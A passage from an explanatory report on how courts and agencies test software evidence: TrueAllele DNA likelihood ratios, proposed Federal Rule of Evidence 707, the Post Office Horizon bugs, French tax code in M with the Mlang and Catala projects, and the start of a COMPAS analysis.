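The prosecution relied on 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped write seven of those. Bove thought this was a matter for cross-examination, because the journals had used anonymous, independent reviewers. The defence also cited a STRmix decision by another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. That decision relied heavily on a 2021 draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Bove acknowledged that the final 2024 report still noted a lack of public data for an external, independent assessment of such software, but replied that courts have never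 treated additional outside review as decisive.

The opinion also cites a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, from a 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory. A false positive here is a ratio that points to someone who did not contribute DNA. The study used evidence from 72 real criminal cases. Researchers can count false positives in such material by comparing it with people unconnected to the case, but they can't count missed contributors the same way because nobody knows for certain who the contributors were. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how the program performs on mixtures as difficult as Anderson's.

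Anderson's lawyers had cited the average of six defects per 1,000 lines, but Bove dismissed this as speculation because they had not connected it to anything in TrueAllele. Bove also noted that one of Anderson's experts had read part of the code for the *Ellis* case and had reported no specific flaw that supported the argument. Perlin writes in *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a 2026 Forensic Magazine column, that the earlier inspection lasted a week. At 200 lines an hour, a forty-hour week covers 8,000 lines, less than 5% of the program. Bove acknowledges that the expert had wanted more access. The absence of a reported flaw is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound, though the defence offered no evidence that it isn't.

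### The cross-check with five other programs

Cybergenetics had run five publicly available programs on the data from Anderson's gun. Bove writes that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. The figures are in Perlin's column and are shown here with TrueAllele's.

| Program | Uses signal strength | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | no | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | no | 2,300 |
| LRmix | no | 111 million |
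| likeLTD 6.3 | yes | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | yes | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | yes | 17.2 trillion |

The highest of the five other results is about ten billion times the lowest. "Similar" reasonably describes the two results in the trillions, but the other three are similar only in that they also favoured the prosecution. All six results would have counted as "very strong" support on the New York lab's scale, whose top category started at 1,000.

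Much of the spread comes from the data each program uses. If one person left most of the DNA on a gun, that person's alleles tend to give the strongest signals, so a program that measures signal strength can work out which alleles belong together. A program that uses only a list of alleles has to allow for many more combinations, so more strangers fit the evidence and the ratio is lower. This difference in data doesn't explain why LRmix and Lab Retriever, which both ignore signal strength, differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. Different assumptions about drop-out may partly explain that gap.

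Whether the spread matters depends on the other evidence. The gun was in a bag with Anderson's ID. If the chance that he had handled the gun seemed to be 50% before the DNA evidence, even the lowest ratio, 1,710, would reduce the chance that he hadn't to about 1 in 1,700. But suppose police had no other evidence and had found a suspect by searching a database of a million people. If the starting odds are one in a million, a ratio of 1,710 raises the probability that the sample contains his DNA to only 0.17%, while a ratio of 11.5 trillion makes the odds more than ten million to one that it does.

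The cross-check has some value as a test of TrueAllele's code, because a fault that inflated the ratio a thousandfold would have made TrueAllele stand out from the other two programs that use signal strength. A smaller error could have gone unnoticed, because TrueAllele's own results vary from run to run. Heimdahl and Matthews cite a case in which Cybergenetics analysed one sample four times and got ratios from 389 million to 17.8 billion, a 46-fold range, though Perlin reports five consistent runs for Anderson's gun. Comparing programs also doesn't protect against a mistake they share, such as a wrong assumption about how many people contributed DNA. But anyone with the DNA data can repeat the cross-check, because the five programs are public.

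### What known mixtures can test

As with FST, there is no ground truth for the ratio, so nobody can say which of the six figures for Anderson is correct. Each depends on the data the program uses and on its assumptions about drop-out, allele frequencies and the number of contributors. For the same sample, a program that ignores signal strength can return a ratio in the thousands and one that uses it can return a ratio in the trillions, and both can be correct.

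Known mixtures can still reveal ratios that are too high. Besides checking that ratios fall on the right side of 1, a lab can apply a stricter test, based on a result that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. Write P(E | yes) for the probability of a lab result E if the person contributed, and P(E | no) for its probability if the person did not. The ratio for E is the first divided by the second. To find the average ratio among non-contributors, multiply the ratio for each possible result by the probability of getting that result from a non-contributor, and add up:

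```
average = sum of  P(E | no) × P(E | yes) / P(E | no)
        = sum of  P(E | yes)
        = 1
```

Likelihood ratios for non-contributors should average 1, so at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a lab makes 100,000 comparisons with non-contributors, it should see no more than about 100 such ratios. If it sees 600, the program's large ratios are too high. A program whose ratios are too low would pass this test, so the lab should also check the contributors' results. Ratios of around 1,000 should be about 1,000 times as common among contributors as among non-contributors.

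These tests can check only ratios that are small compared with the number of comparisons. Checking a ratio of 11.5 trillion directly would take trillions of comparisons. In *Anderson*, Perlin put the chance of such a strong false match at 1 in 146 trillion. That number must come from a calculation, since only about eight billion people are alive. A fault in TrueAllele's account of the mixture would probably distort that calculation too. The tests must also use mixtures like the one in the case, with a similar number of people and a similar amount of DNA. Even then, they can't show whether one defendant's data triggered a rarely used line of code. To find out, an expert would have to run the code on that data, as Heimdahl and Matthews asked to do for Ellis.

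### Proposed Rule 707

In *Anderson* and *Caneiro*, experts presented the software's results and the other side could question them. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the reliability requirements for such experts. It does not clearly apply when a party submits a program's output without an expert, or calls a witness who only ran the program. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same requirements to "machine-generated" evidence.

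The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on the proposed rule and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Civil liberties groups and others replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

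On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to publish it again until technical experts had examined it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), explains the changes. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft commentary, judges would consider whether the validation conditions resembled the case at hand, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system. The commentary doesn't mention source code, although Valerie Caproni, the judge who had ordered the release of FST's source code, was on the committee. The rule also wouldn't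 have changed the outcome for Anderson, because Perlin testified and Rule 702 already applied.

Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee scheduled a session with technical experts for October 15, 2026, partly to ask whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

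## Error logs as evidence in the Post Office Horizon case

In the British Post Office case, the most useful evidence was the supplier's own fault records, whereas the lawyers in the DNA cases argued mostly about source code. The Post Office introduced the Horizon computer system in its branches in 2000, and Fujitsu, the supplier, ran it. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, after Horizon showed money missing. A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) on whether Horizon itself could have caused such shortfalls.

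### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Horizon recorded every sale, bill payment and cash delivery in a branch. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the branch's cash and stock were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then used the recorded transactions to calculate what should be there at the end. For example, if a branch started with £10,000 in cash and Horizon recorded £50,000 coming in and £45,000 going out, Horizon's closing figure would be £15,000. If the sub-postmaster counted only £14,000, the branch had a shortfall of £1,000. The sub-postmaster had to pay that money or ask for time to pay before the next trading period could begin.

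Counting the cash again doesn't reveal which figure is wrong. Someone may have stolen £1,000 or given a customer too much change, or Horizon may have recorded a payment that nobody made. To find out, the sub-postmaster needed to know how Horizon had calculated the £15,000, but Fujitsu held the records that could reveal a software fault.

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which gave it some protection against errors. Each transaction changes two totals by matching amounts, so an entry with one half missing is easy to spot. But if a program records a complete transaction twice, both copies balance and the check doesn't detect the duplicate.

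### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which repealed section 69 and left courts with an older common-law presumption about machines. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal, partly because it accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by bad input.

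Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption that a computer was working correctly is rebuttable. A defendant can defeat it with evidence of a fault, but a sub-postmaster usually had only an unexplained shortfall. It was difficult to ask Fujitsu for the record of a particular fault without knowing that the fault existed.

### Two experts, two methods

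Each side in the 2019 case had one computer expert. Jason Coyne, the sub-postmasters' expert, started with Fujitsu's support records. Fujitsu staff opened a ticket, called a PEAK, when they investigated a problem, and kept a known-error log describing the problems they had identified. Coyne and a small team looked at about 7,500 tickets and log entries to work out what had gone wrong and whether it could have changed a branch's accounts.

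Robert Worden, for the Post Office, began with the system's design and read about a tenth as many of these documents. He then estimated how often bugs could have caused shortfalls. His example was a bug that had struck 16 times, with an average effect of £1,000:

```
13,560 branches × 12 months × 19 years = about 3 million monthly accounts
3 million / 0.37 (claimants' branches were smaller) = about 8 million
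chance of this bug in one claimant's account = 16 / 8 million

= 2 in a million
bugs needed for a 1-in-10 chance = 0.1 / (2 in a million) = 50,000
```

Worden applied a factor of 0.37 because the claimants' branches handled fewer transactions than average, so bugs had fewer chances to affect them. Since the experts had found only a few comparable bugs, he concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon. He estimated that bugs accounted for at most 0.4% of the losses they claimed.

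The two-in-a-million figure is calculated correctly, but it is the chance that the bug struck a randomly chosen account. When a sub-postmaster already has a £1,000 shortfall, the relevant probability is that a bug caused it, which depends on how common the other causes are. Suppose that, across 3 million accounts, bugs produced 200 shortfalls of about £1,000, and theft and counter mistakes produced another 200. Bugs would have affected only one account in 15,000 but caused half of the shortfalls.

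Fraser, the judge, called Worden's method "wholly flawed". The claimants were not a random sample, because they had come forward after shortfalls they blamed on Horizon. Nobody knew how many bugs there were, how often each had occurred or how much money was involved. The effects of a bug also depended on the branch's business. A fault in foreign currency transactions could cause a £50 discrepancy on a £50 sale in one branch and a £10,000 discrepancy on a £10,000 sale in another. When the Post Office's barrister compared bugs to lightning, Coyne replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to hit one person five times, which is how often he thought one bug had affected a single branch.

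Mr Justice Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence for other reasons too. The court had asked whether bugs had the *potential* to affect branch accounts, but Worden looked for actual losses that nobody had corrected. If the Post Office corrected an account several months later, he called the effect "transient". Worden also sided with Fujitsu on a disputed fact. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said its staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied this and then accepted it, but Worden did not change his opinion. Fraser considered this a serious failure of impartiality.

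Coyne's evidence had weaknesses as well. The experts had agreed that between 12 and 29 bugs had probably caused lasting discrepancies, but under questioning Coyne reduced the upper figure to 13, then changed it to 21 and finally 22. Fraser, the judge, accepted his explanation that he had miscounted under pressure and that some of the 29 concerned other issues. Coyne also pointed out that more than 10,000 transactions a week needed manual intervention. Fraser agreed that this suggested something was wrong, but it is weaker evidence than the tickets because Horizon processed about six million transactions a day and some mismatches came from failed communication with banks.

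The court's list of faults, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), has 29 entries. Fifteen concern the original system, 12 Horizon Online, which replaced it in 2010, and two both. Five of the 29 had no effect on branch accounts. Both experts agreed that Horizon had become relatively robust by 2019, partly because the Post Office had found bugs in live use and had them fixed. Its robustness in 2019 is little evidence of how reliable it was in earlier years.

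Coyne's method could show that a type of shortfall might come from Horizon, but not that a bug had caused a particular claimant's loss. The court left the causes of individual losses for later trials, which never took place because the parties settled.

### How £8,000 became £32,000

The Dalmellington bug shows how a software fault could produce a false balance. Some sub-postmasters also ran an "outreach" service in a mobile van or village hall, and sent cash there from their main branch in barcoded pouches. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes what happened in 2015 when one of them tried to transfer £8,000:

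1. Horizon had automatically logged the user out. The log-out script should have closed another script that ran after log-on, but it left that script on a list of unfinished tasks.
2. The user logged back in and recorded the pouch. Horizon checked the list to see whether the task was complete. Because the old script was still there, the delivery screen stayed open and the user could press Enter again.
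3. Each extra press repeated the last part of the task, which recorded the cash transfer and printed a receipt.
4. The user pressed Enter three more times, so Horizon recorded four transfers of £8,000, or £32,000 in total.

Only £8,000 had moved. If Horizon counted all four transfers as cash received, its cash figure for the branch would be £24,000 too high, and the branch would show a shortfall of that amount.

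To an outsider, the bug looked like someone entering the same delivery repeatedly by mistake. The Post Office raised this point in its defence, but Fraser thought it helped the sub-postmasters, since it meant the bug left no visible sign. The Law Commission's reasoning about computer errors doesn't fit this case, because the fault wasn't obvious and could easily pass for bad input.

The duplicates were traceable because each pouch was supposed to have its own barcode. Fujitsu searched its files for repeated barcodes and found 112 possible cases since February 2010. To tell whether a person or a program had duplicated an entry, the investigators also needed the ticket for the Dalmellington incident and an analysis of the scripts.

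Even the barcodes were not completely reliable. The Post Office concluded that two of the apparent cases, for £25,000 and £2,500, involved different pouches with the same barcode. It apparently did not check this with the sub-postmasters at those branches.

In 108 of the 112 cases, either the Post Office or the sub-postmaster had corrected the error at the time. Fraser found no evidence that any sub-postmaster had ultimately paid for this bug. But these corrections did not alert anyone to the cause, and Fujitsu's support centre received no calls about the bug from 2010 to 2014, when 96 of the cases occurred. The errors became rarer after two of the listed fixes, in 2010 and 2011, but neither company recognised that a bug was causing them until late 2015. Fujitsu fixed it in January 2016.

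### The records an expert needs

A complete transaction log lets an expert recalculate a disputed balance. In another Horizon bug, the system failed to delete temporary data from late 2010 and reused the old figures in new accounts a year later. The bug affected 14 branches, one of which had a false loss of £9,799.88. The audit trail still contained the right transactions. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, explained that an investigator could get the correct figure by adding the logged transactions to the previous period's balances. The Post Office argued that management data from another system, Credence, was good enough for investigating branches, but Fraser found that Credence would have been wrong in this case.

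The log for the Dalmellington bug had four transfers where there should have been one, so recalculating the balance would not have exposed the bug. An expert would need to compare the log with something outside it, such as the number of pouches the main branch sent.

A fault history helps an expert recognise such a problem, but it has to be complete. Fujitsu staff did not always add known errors to the log. One ticket described support staff who had more access to the branch database than they should have, and noted that no log entry was required. A single log entry could also cover many incidents, so anyone who read only the log could underestimate how often a fault occurred. The Post Office disclosed another 5,000 log entries in October 2019, three months after the trial hearings ended.

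The error history also has to reach the people who need it. Fujitsu had known for years about a fault in Riposte, the software that copied data between branches and data centres in the original Horizon. The fault could disrupt transfers of cash within a branch. A Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006 that the problem had been "around for years" and affected some branches "most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the sub-postmasters about it.

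Changes made from outside the branch need their own record. When Fujitsu made an authorised change that might affect a branch's accounts, it filled in a form that usually included the branch's six-digit code, so an expert could search the forms for changes to a particular branch. Coyne asked for them in July 2018, but the Post Office's lawyers said they were irrelevant. During the trial, Worden realised how useful they could be and wrote a third report based on them, which the Post Office never asked the court to admit. Even a full set of these forms would cover only the changes that staff had reported. Ernst & Young, the Post Office's auditor, warned in 2011 that weak controls increased the risk of unauthorised changes to the software.

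An expert must also know which version of the program produced the disputed figure. Horizon had 19,842 release notes about software changes over its lifetime, roughly 20 a week. The ticket for a 2010 bug shows why dates matter. On September 13, a sub-postmaster reported a discrepancy of £109. Fujitsu traced it to the screen for closing a trading period. If a user cancelled the process and then completed it in the same session, the discrepancy disappeared at the counter but remained in the central accounts.

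The ticket lists the file that programmers changed on September 24. The fix was ready by mid-October, but it worked only on counters with an upgrade that Fujitsu was still piloting, so two branches could have run different versions on the same day. To decide whether this bug could have affected a branch's account closed on October 20, an expert would need to know which version the branch was using.

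### Reform in Britain and logging in the EU

In January 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice asked, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), whether the law should change. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption that followed it are outdated. They pointed out that software now helps identify suspects and even write witness statements.

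Restoring section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. A prosecutor could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon was working properly, and Fujitsu's witnesses were at first wrong about remote access. Giving defendants the fault records and the log of remote changes would probably have helped more.

The Starmer government's call for evidence closed on April 15, 2025. The ministry's web page still labelled it a "closed call for evidence" after that government left office in 2026. That label normally changes when the government publishes a response.

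Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

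The duty would not have covered Horizon, an ordinary accounting program that followed rules written by people. For the systems it does cover, companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Fujitsu needed more than five years of records to find the 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington bug.

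## French tax software that outsiders could read but not run

The French tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), calculates income tax with a program that it maintains in-house and updates every year. In 2016, after losing a court case, it published the source code of the program's tax rules. Outsiders could read the rules but couldn't use them to reproduce a tax bill, because the DGFiP had withheld two other parts of the system.

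### The student who asked for the code

In May 2014 an economics student asked the French tax authority (DGFiP) for the source code of its online income tax simulator. He was working on a short government contract for OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits. The economist Thomas Piketty had also been unable to get the finance ministry's algorithms and had to build his own simulator to study the fairness of French taxes, according to a Senate report cited in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale.

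The student got no favourable answer, so he went to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), which gives opinions on disputes over access to official documents. The DGFiP told the commission that the code consisted of many files that would need heavy processing before anyone could use them, so the document he wanted should count as non-existent. CADA (2015) disagreed, saying that an administration doesn't have to create a new document but can't refuse to hand over an existing one on the grounds that the recipient may struggle to use it.

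The DGFiP still didn't release the code, and the student sued. The ministry argued that European law on reusing public information excludes computer programs. It also argued that French law requires the disclosure only of finished documents, and that software is never finished because programmers keep changing it. In March 2016 the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016) rejected both arguments. It held that the European directives don't affect national access rules, and that each version of a program is a finished document. The court gave the ministry two months to hand over the code, but refused to order the release of versions going back to 2005, because the student had asked CADA only for the latest one. By April 1 the DGFiP had made the code public, according to a Le Figaro article excerpted by the free-software association April (2016).

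The student had won a right to the files as the DGFiP held them, but not to a program that would run.

### What a blank box means in M

The DGFiP writes its tax rules in M, a language it designed for the purpose in 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, counted about 92,000 lines in the 2018 edition. Some rules reject impossible tax returns, such as one that ticks both "single" and "married". Most calculate a value, like this one, adapted from a made-up example in their paper:

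```
tax_break = if (children + 0 > 2)
            then max(minimum_break, tax_owed * 20 / 100)
            else minimum_break
```

A household with three or more children gets a tax break of 20% of the tax it owes or the minimum break, whichever is larger. Other households get the minimum. The "+ 0" changes the result when a taxpayer leaves a box blank, because M then gives the variable a special value, *undefined*. M treats an undefined value as zero when adding it to a number or subtracting it from one. But comparing an undefined value with a number gives another undefined value, and so does an "if" whose condition is undefined.

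Suppose a childless household owes €1,000 and leaves the box for children blank. The minimum tax break is €200. With the "+ 0", the number of children becomes 0, so the household gets the €200 break and pays €800. Without it, the comparison is undefined, and so is the tax break. When a later rule subtracts the break from €1,000, the result is still €1,000, so the household pays €200 too much.

M also rounds in its own way. It adds 0.50005 to a positive number and drops the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3, whereas ordinary rounding gives 2.

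All of this depends on the compiler, the program that translates M into the C programming language so that a computer can run it. The rules alone don't make it clear, and the compiler was one of the two parts that the DGFiP had not published.

### The 35,000 missing lines

The other missing part was the program that runs the rules. In the 1990s the DGFiP began to run them more than once for the same household with different inputs, for example to show a taxpayer the effect of a reform. M had no way to express this, and the DGFiP lacked the expertise to extend the language. Instead, it wrote a controlling program in C called "inter", which grew to 35,000 lines. The DGFiP did not release it because it feared someone could exploit security flaws in the C code.

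One of the controlling program's jobs concerns tax benefits. In outline, it does the following:

1. It checks whether the household has claimed any benefits of this type or paid a deposit.
2. It temporarily blanks the benefit entries and runs all the rules.
3. It keeps five of the results, discards the others and restores the entries.
4. It stores those results in variables for a later run of the rules to use.

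Someone who ran the published rules only once, on the household's real figures, would leave those variables blank. M accepts blanks, so the program could return a wrong amount without an error message. In New York, reading FST's full code had exposed a rule that the lab's descriptions left out, but a reader of the French rules could see that the variables existed without learning how the DGFiP filled them.

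### Rebuilding the calculator

Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out how M behaves. They began with black-box testing, typing invented households by hand into a simplified simulator on the DGFiP's website and correcting their account of M whenever the simulator's answer differed from theirs. The DGFiP took them seriously because of this work and let them read the compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took no information away. They could then understand "inter" and the unusual rounding. An ordinary taxpayer, or an expert hired for one tax dispute, would be unlikely to get that access.

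They wrote a precise definition of M in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that under this definition any well-formed M program ends in a value or an error. They also designed M++, a small language for rewriting the logic of "inter" without C. Their compiler, Mlang, which anyone can download and run, combines the published M rules with the M++ file and produces a program in C or Python.

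The researchers tested Mlang on the DGFiP's private collection of test households, which lawyers write by hand. They extracted 476 usable cases, and Mlang gave the official result in all of them. They also altered these households at random and threw out any that the rules rejected, which left 1,267 new cases. Mlang matched the official software on all of these too. The match had to be exact, and when the researchers changed how the computer rounds the last digit of its internal calculations, they got wrong answers.

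A 100% match is strong evidence, but only for the kinds of household in the tests. The random cases were very similar to the originals and covered even less of the code. The researchers therefore used a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of a program. It produced about 30,000 households, which they reduced to 275, and these exposed a few bugs in Mlang. The DGFiP also had not shared its tests for households whose tax changes after an audit, so the 100% figure doesn't cover those households.

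The DGFiP formally approved Mlang as a replacement for its old compiler in 2020, and by September 2022 Mlang passed all the DGFiP's private tests for income from 2018 to 2021. The project's documentation, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, warns that this shows only that Mlang reproduces the DGFiP's calculation. If a rule in M misstates the tax code, Mlang will reproduce the error. The project's public repository has been read-only since January 2026, but this doesn't show which compiler the DGFiP now uses.

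### Catala puts the law beside the code

To find a misreading of the law, a reviewer has to compare each rule in the code with the law it implements. M makes this slow, because its variables have names like V_0AC and descriptions that refer to boxes on the tax form. Catala, a language designed for statutes (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), puts each paragraph of the law in the program file with its code directly underneath.

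Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home don't pay tax on the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The law caps this exclusion at $250,000 and then makes an exception for some married couples. In Catala the two passages look roughly like this, with the law paraphrased and the code simplified:

```
LAW (b)(1): At most $250,000 of the profit is tax-free.

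    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

LAW (b)(2)(A): For a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither used this exclusion in the past two years.

    exception definition gain_cap
      under condition paragraph_A_applies
      consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose a couple filing jointly sell their home at a profit of $400,000. If both have owned it and lived there for six years, and neither has recently used the exclusion, the exception applies and the whole profit is tax-free. If one of them moved in only a year before the sale, the exception doesn't apply. Another paragraph then sets the couple's limit at the sum of what each could have excluded if unmarried, which is $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so they pay tax on $150,000.

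Statutes usually state the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. In most programming languages, programmers test for special cases first, so a lawyer would have to match the statute's paragraphs with code in a different order. A Catala file keeps the order of the law, and the compiler works out the order of the calculation.

Catala also catches some mistakes automatically. If the programmer leaves out the word "exception" above, two definitions of the cap apply to a qualifying couple and neither has priority, so the program stops with an error. If the programmer forgot the whole exception, the program would run and give every couple the $250,000 cap, but a reviewer reading the file would find a paragraph of law with no code under it. Catala's designers also proved the core steps of the compiler correct, which gives some assurance that the running program means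 the same as the code the lawyer reviewed.

### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

In French agencies, lawyers normally write a plain-language specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, told Communications of the ACM that law and programming are "two worlds that don't talk to each other". At one agency where Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff, programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. With Catala, a programmer writes the code while a lawyer checks it against the text of the law.

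The Catala team did this for Section 121 with American tax lawyers. To write the code, they had to settle points that a reader of the statute could easily skip. Catala has no built-in year, for example, so they had to decide how long "2 years" is. Because a tax regulation sets a year at 365 days, the program tests for 730 days. The code also makes clear that the seller's two years of ownership and two years of residence don't have to overlap.

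To find out whether lawyers can review such code, the team showed part of the Section 121 program to 18 French law students who had never programmed. The team had secretly reversed one comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction, ten minutes of reading and fifteen minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of the seven had spotted the error, but the other five were ready to certify code that contained it. The team found the results very encouraging, though it admits that the study was not rigorous. The students also didn't know American tax law. Lawyers reviewing such code should probably also run some worked examples, which are good at exposing a reversed comparison.

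In the team's work on French family benefits, by contrast, reading found a fault that testing had missed. They translated the whole calculation, spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, into about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared the translation's results with those of the government's online benefits simulator and found no differences. The simulator could not handle a child in the care of social services, so the team turned to its source code, which was public as part of OpenFisca, the project the student worked on in 2014.

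There they found a mistake in a different rule. Article L755-12 exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits, but the simulator's code applied the cap anyway. Their test households evidently didn't include such a family with an income above the cap. OpenFisca corrected the code after the team reported the error. Because the error was in a public simulator, it doesn't show that the agency had paid any family the wrong amount.

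### Ambiguity, judgement and old systems

Catala suits laws that describe a calculation. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) point out in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* that if a passage has two reasonable meanings, the programmer has to choose one. An outside expert can see that choice in the code and argue against it, though only a court can decide which reading is right.

Other questions need human judgement before the program can run. The Section 121 program takes as input the dates when the home was the seller's principal residence. If the seller divides the year between two houses, a person has to decide which one is the principal residence, and the program will accept either answer.

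Translation is also slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of Section 121. At that rate the whole section would take more than 50 hours, although the team expects the rest to be easier. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and parliament keeps amending it.

An agency has good reason to be careful about replacing a working program, even one that is hard to read. The French military tried three times to modernise its payroll software, which had to handle 174 different bonuses and supplements. The new system was so unreliable that some military families received a payment of three cents, and the state had to scrap it.

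One way to reduce the risk is to rebuild a calculation that an agency already runs and compare the two. *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) describes doing this with the housing benefit calculation in CRISTAL, the production system of the family benefits agency, CNAF. *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (Université Paris-Saclay, 2026) reports that the Catala team had completed two proofs of concept by March 2026, one with CNAF and one with the DGFiP. These trials don't show that either agency uses Catala to pay benefits or send out tax bills.

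### Language models as translators

Language models could reduce the work of translating law into Catala. Lorenzo and colleagues collected 591 legal provisions that people had already translated, and tested several models on 89 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala 2% of the time with no examples in the prompt, and 89% of the time with 16 examples. The best models trained on Catala code reached 93%.

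The models also got the content of the law wrong. In one case, a model extracted the correct amount of €8.70 but made up the dates on which the rule applied, because they weren't in the passage it had received. In another, the code had syntax errors, left out an exception introduced by "sauf" ("except") in the law, and added a date condition. Most of the scores in the study measure how closely the output resembles the human translation, not how often it would calculate the right benefit. The researchers don't claim that anyone could use the output without corrections, but they think it could help a lawyer and a programmer working together.

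Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and researchers have also found better ways to use them, such as having the model write the rules and an ordinary program apply them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using a language model to help translate text from the US tax code into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Adding the Prolog rules to GPT-4o's prompt did not significantly improve its reasoning, but running them in a Prolog system worked better for finding inconsistencies. The Prolog system also gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can read the rules it used.

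Another method is to check the model's code against completed tax returns. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate American tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model was 66% accurate on its own. They then compared the programs' results, cell by cell, with returns that people had prepared for OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the system repair the parts that disagreed. The repaired programs got every cell right on 51 returns the system had not seen.

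This is an impressive improvement, but 51 returns is a small test for a tax system. A program that failed on one return in 20 would still have a 7% chance of getting all 51 right. The method also needs correct returns to compare with, so it would be harder to use on a new law. And it starts from forms and instructions, which the tax authority wrote based on its own reading of the law. If that reading is wrong, the program can match every return and still calculate the wrong tax.

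## COMPAS and learned scores a person can recompute by hand

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Courts, jails and parole boards in several American states have used its scores. The weights in a score like this come from data about past offenders, whereas people wrote every line of the French tax rules. Northpointe (now called equivant), which makes COMPAS, keeps the weights secret, as Cybergenetics does with TrueAllele's code. Since 2016, outsiders have had thousands of COMPAS scores to study, along with records of who was later arrested, but they still disagree about what the formula does.

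### What outsiders could see

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Defendants answer some, and staff answer others from criminal records. The questions include how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage and whether a parent was ever in jail. The program produces scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Most of the questions are about a person's needs, such as housing or drug treatment. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a statement from 2018, put the number of inputs to the risk score at six. The count depends on what qualifies as an input. The company's manual for practitioners gave this formula for the risk of violent crime, with *w* standing for weights that it did not disclose:

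```
violent risk = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w)
             + (history of violence × w)
             + (vocation and education × w)
             + (history of noncompliance × w)
```

The formula has five terms, but the last three are subscales that summarise up to 26 questionnaire answers. The manual listed which answers went into each subscale without explaining how to combine them.

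The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, released the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 in response to a public records request from ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica matched the scores with public criminal records by name and date of birth. The matched data gave outsiders each person's age, criminal record, score and later arrests, but not the formula or each person's answers to questions about work, education and drugs.

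### Two readings of one table

For 7,214 people, ProPublica had at least two years of information about what happened after the assessment. The figures for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
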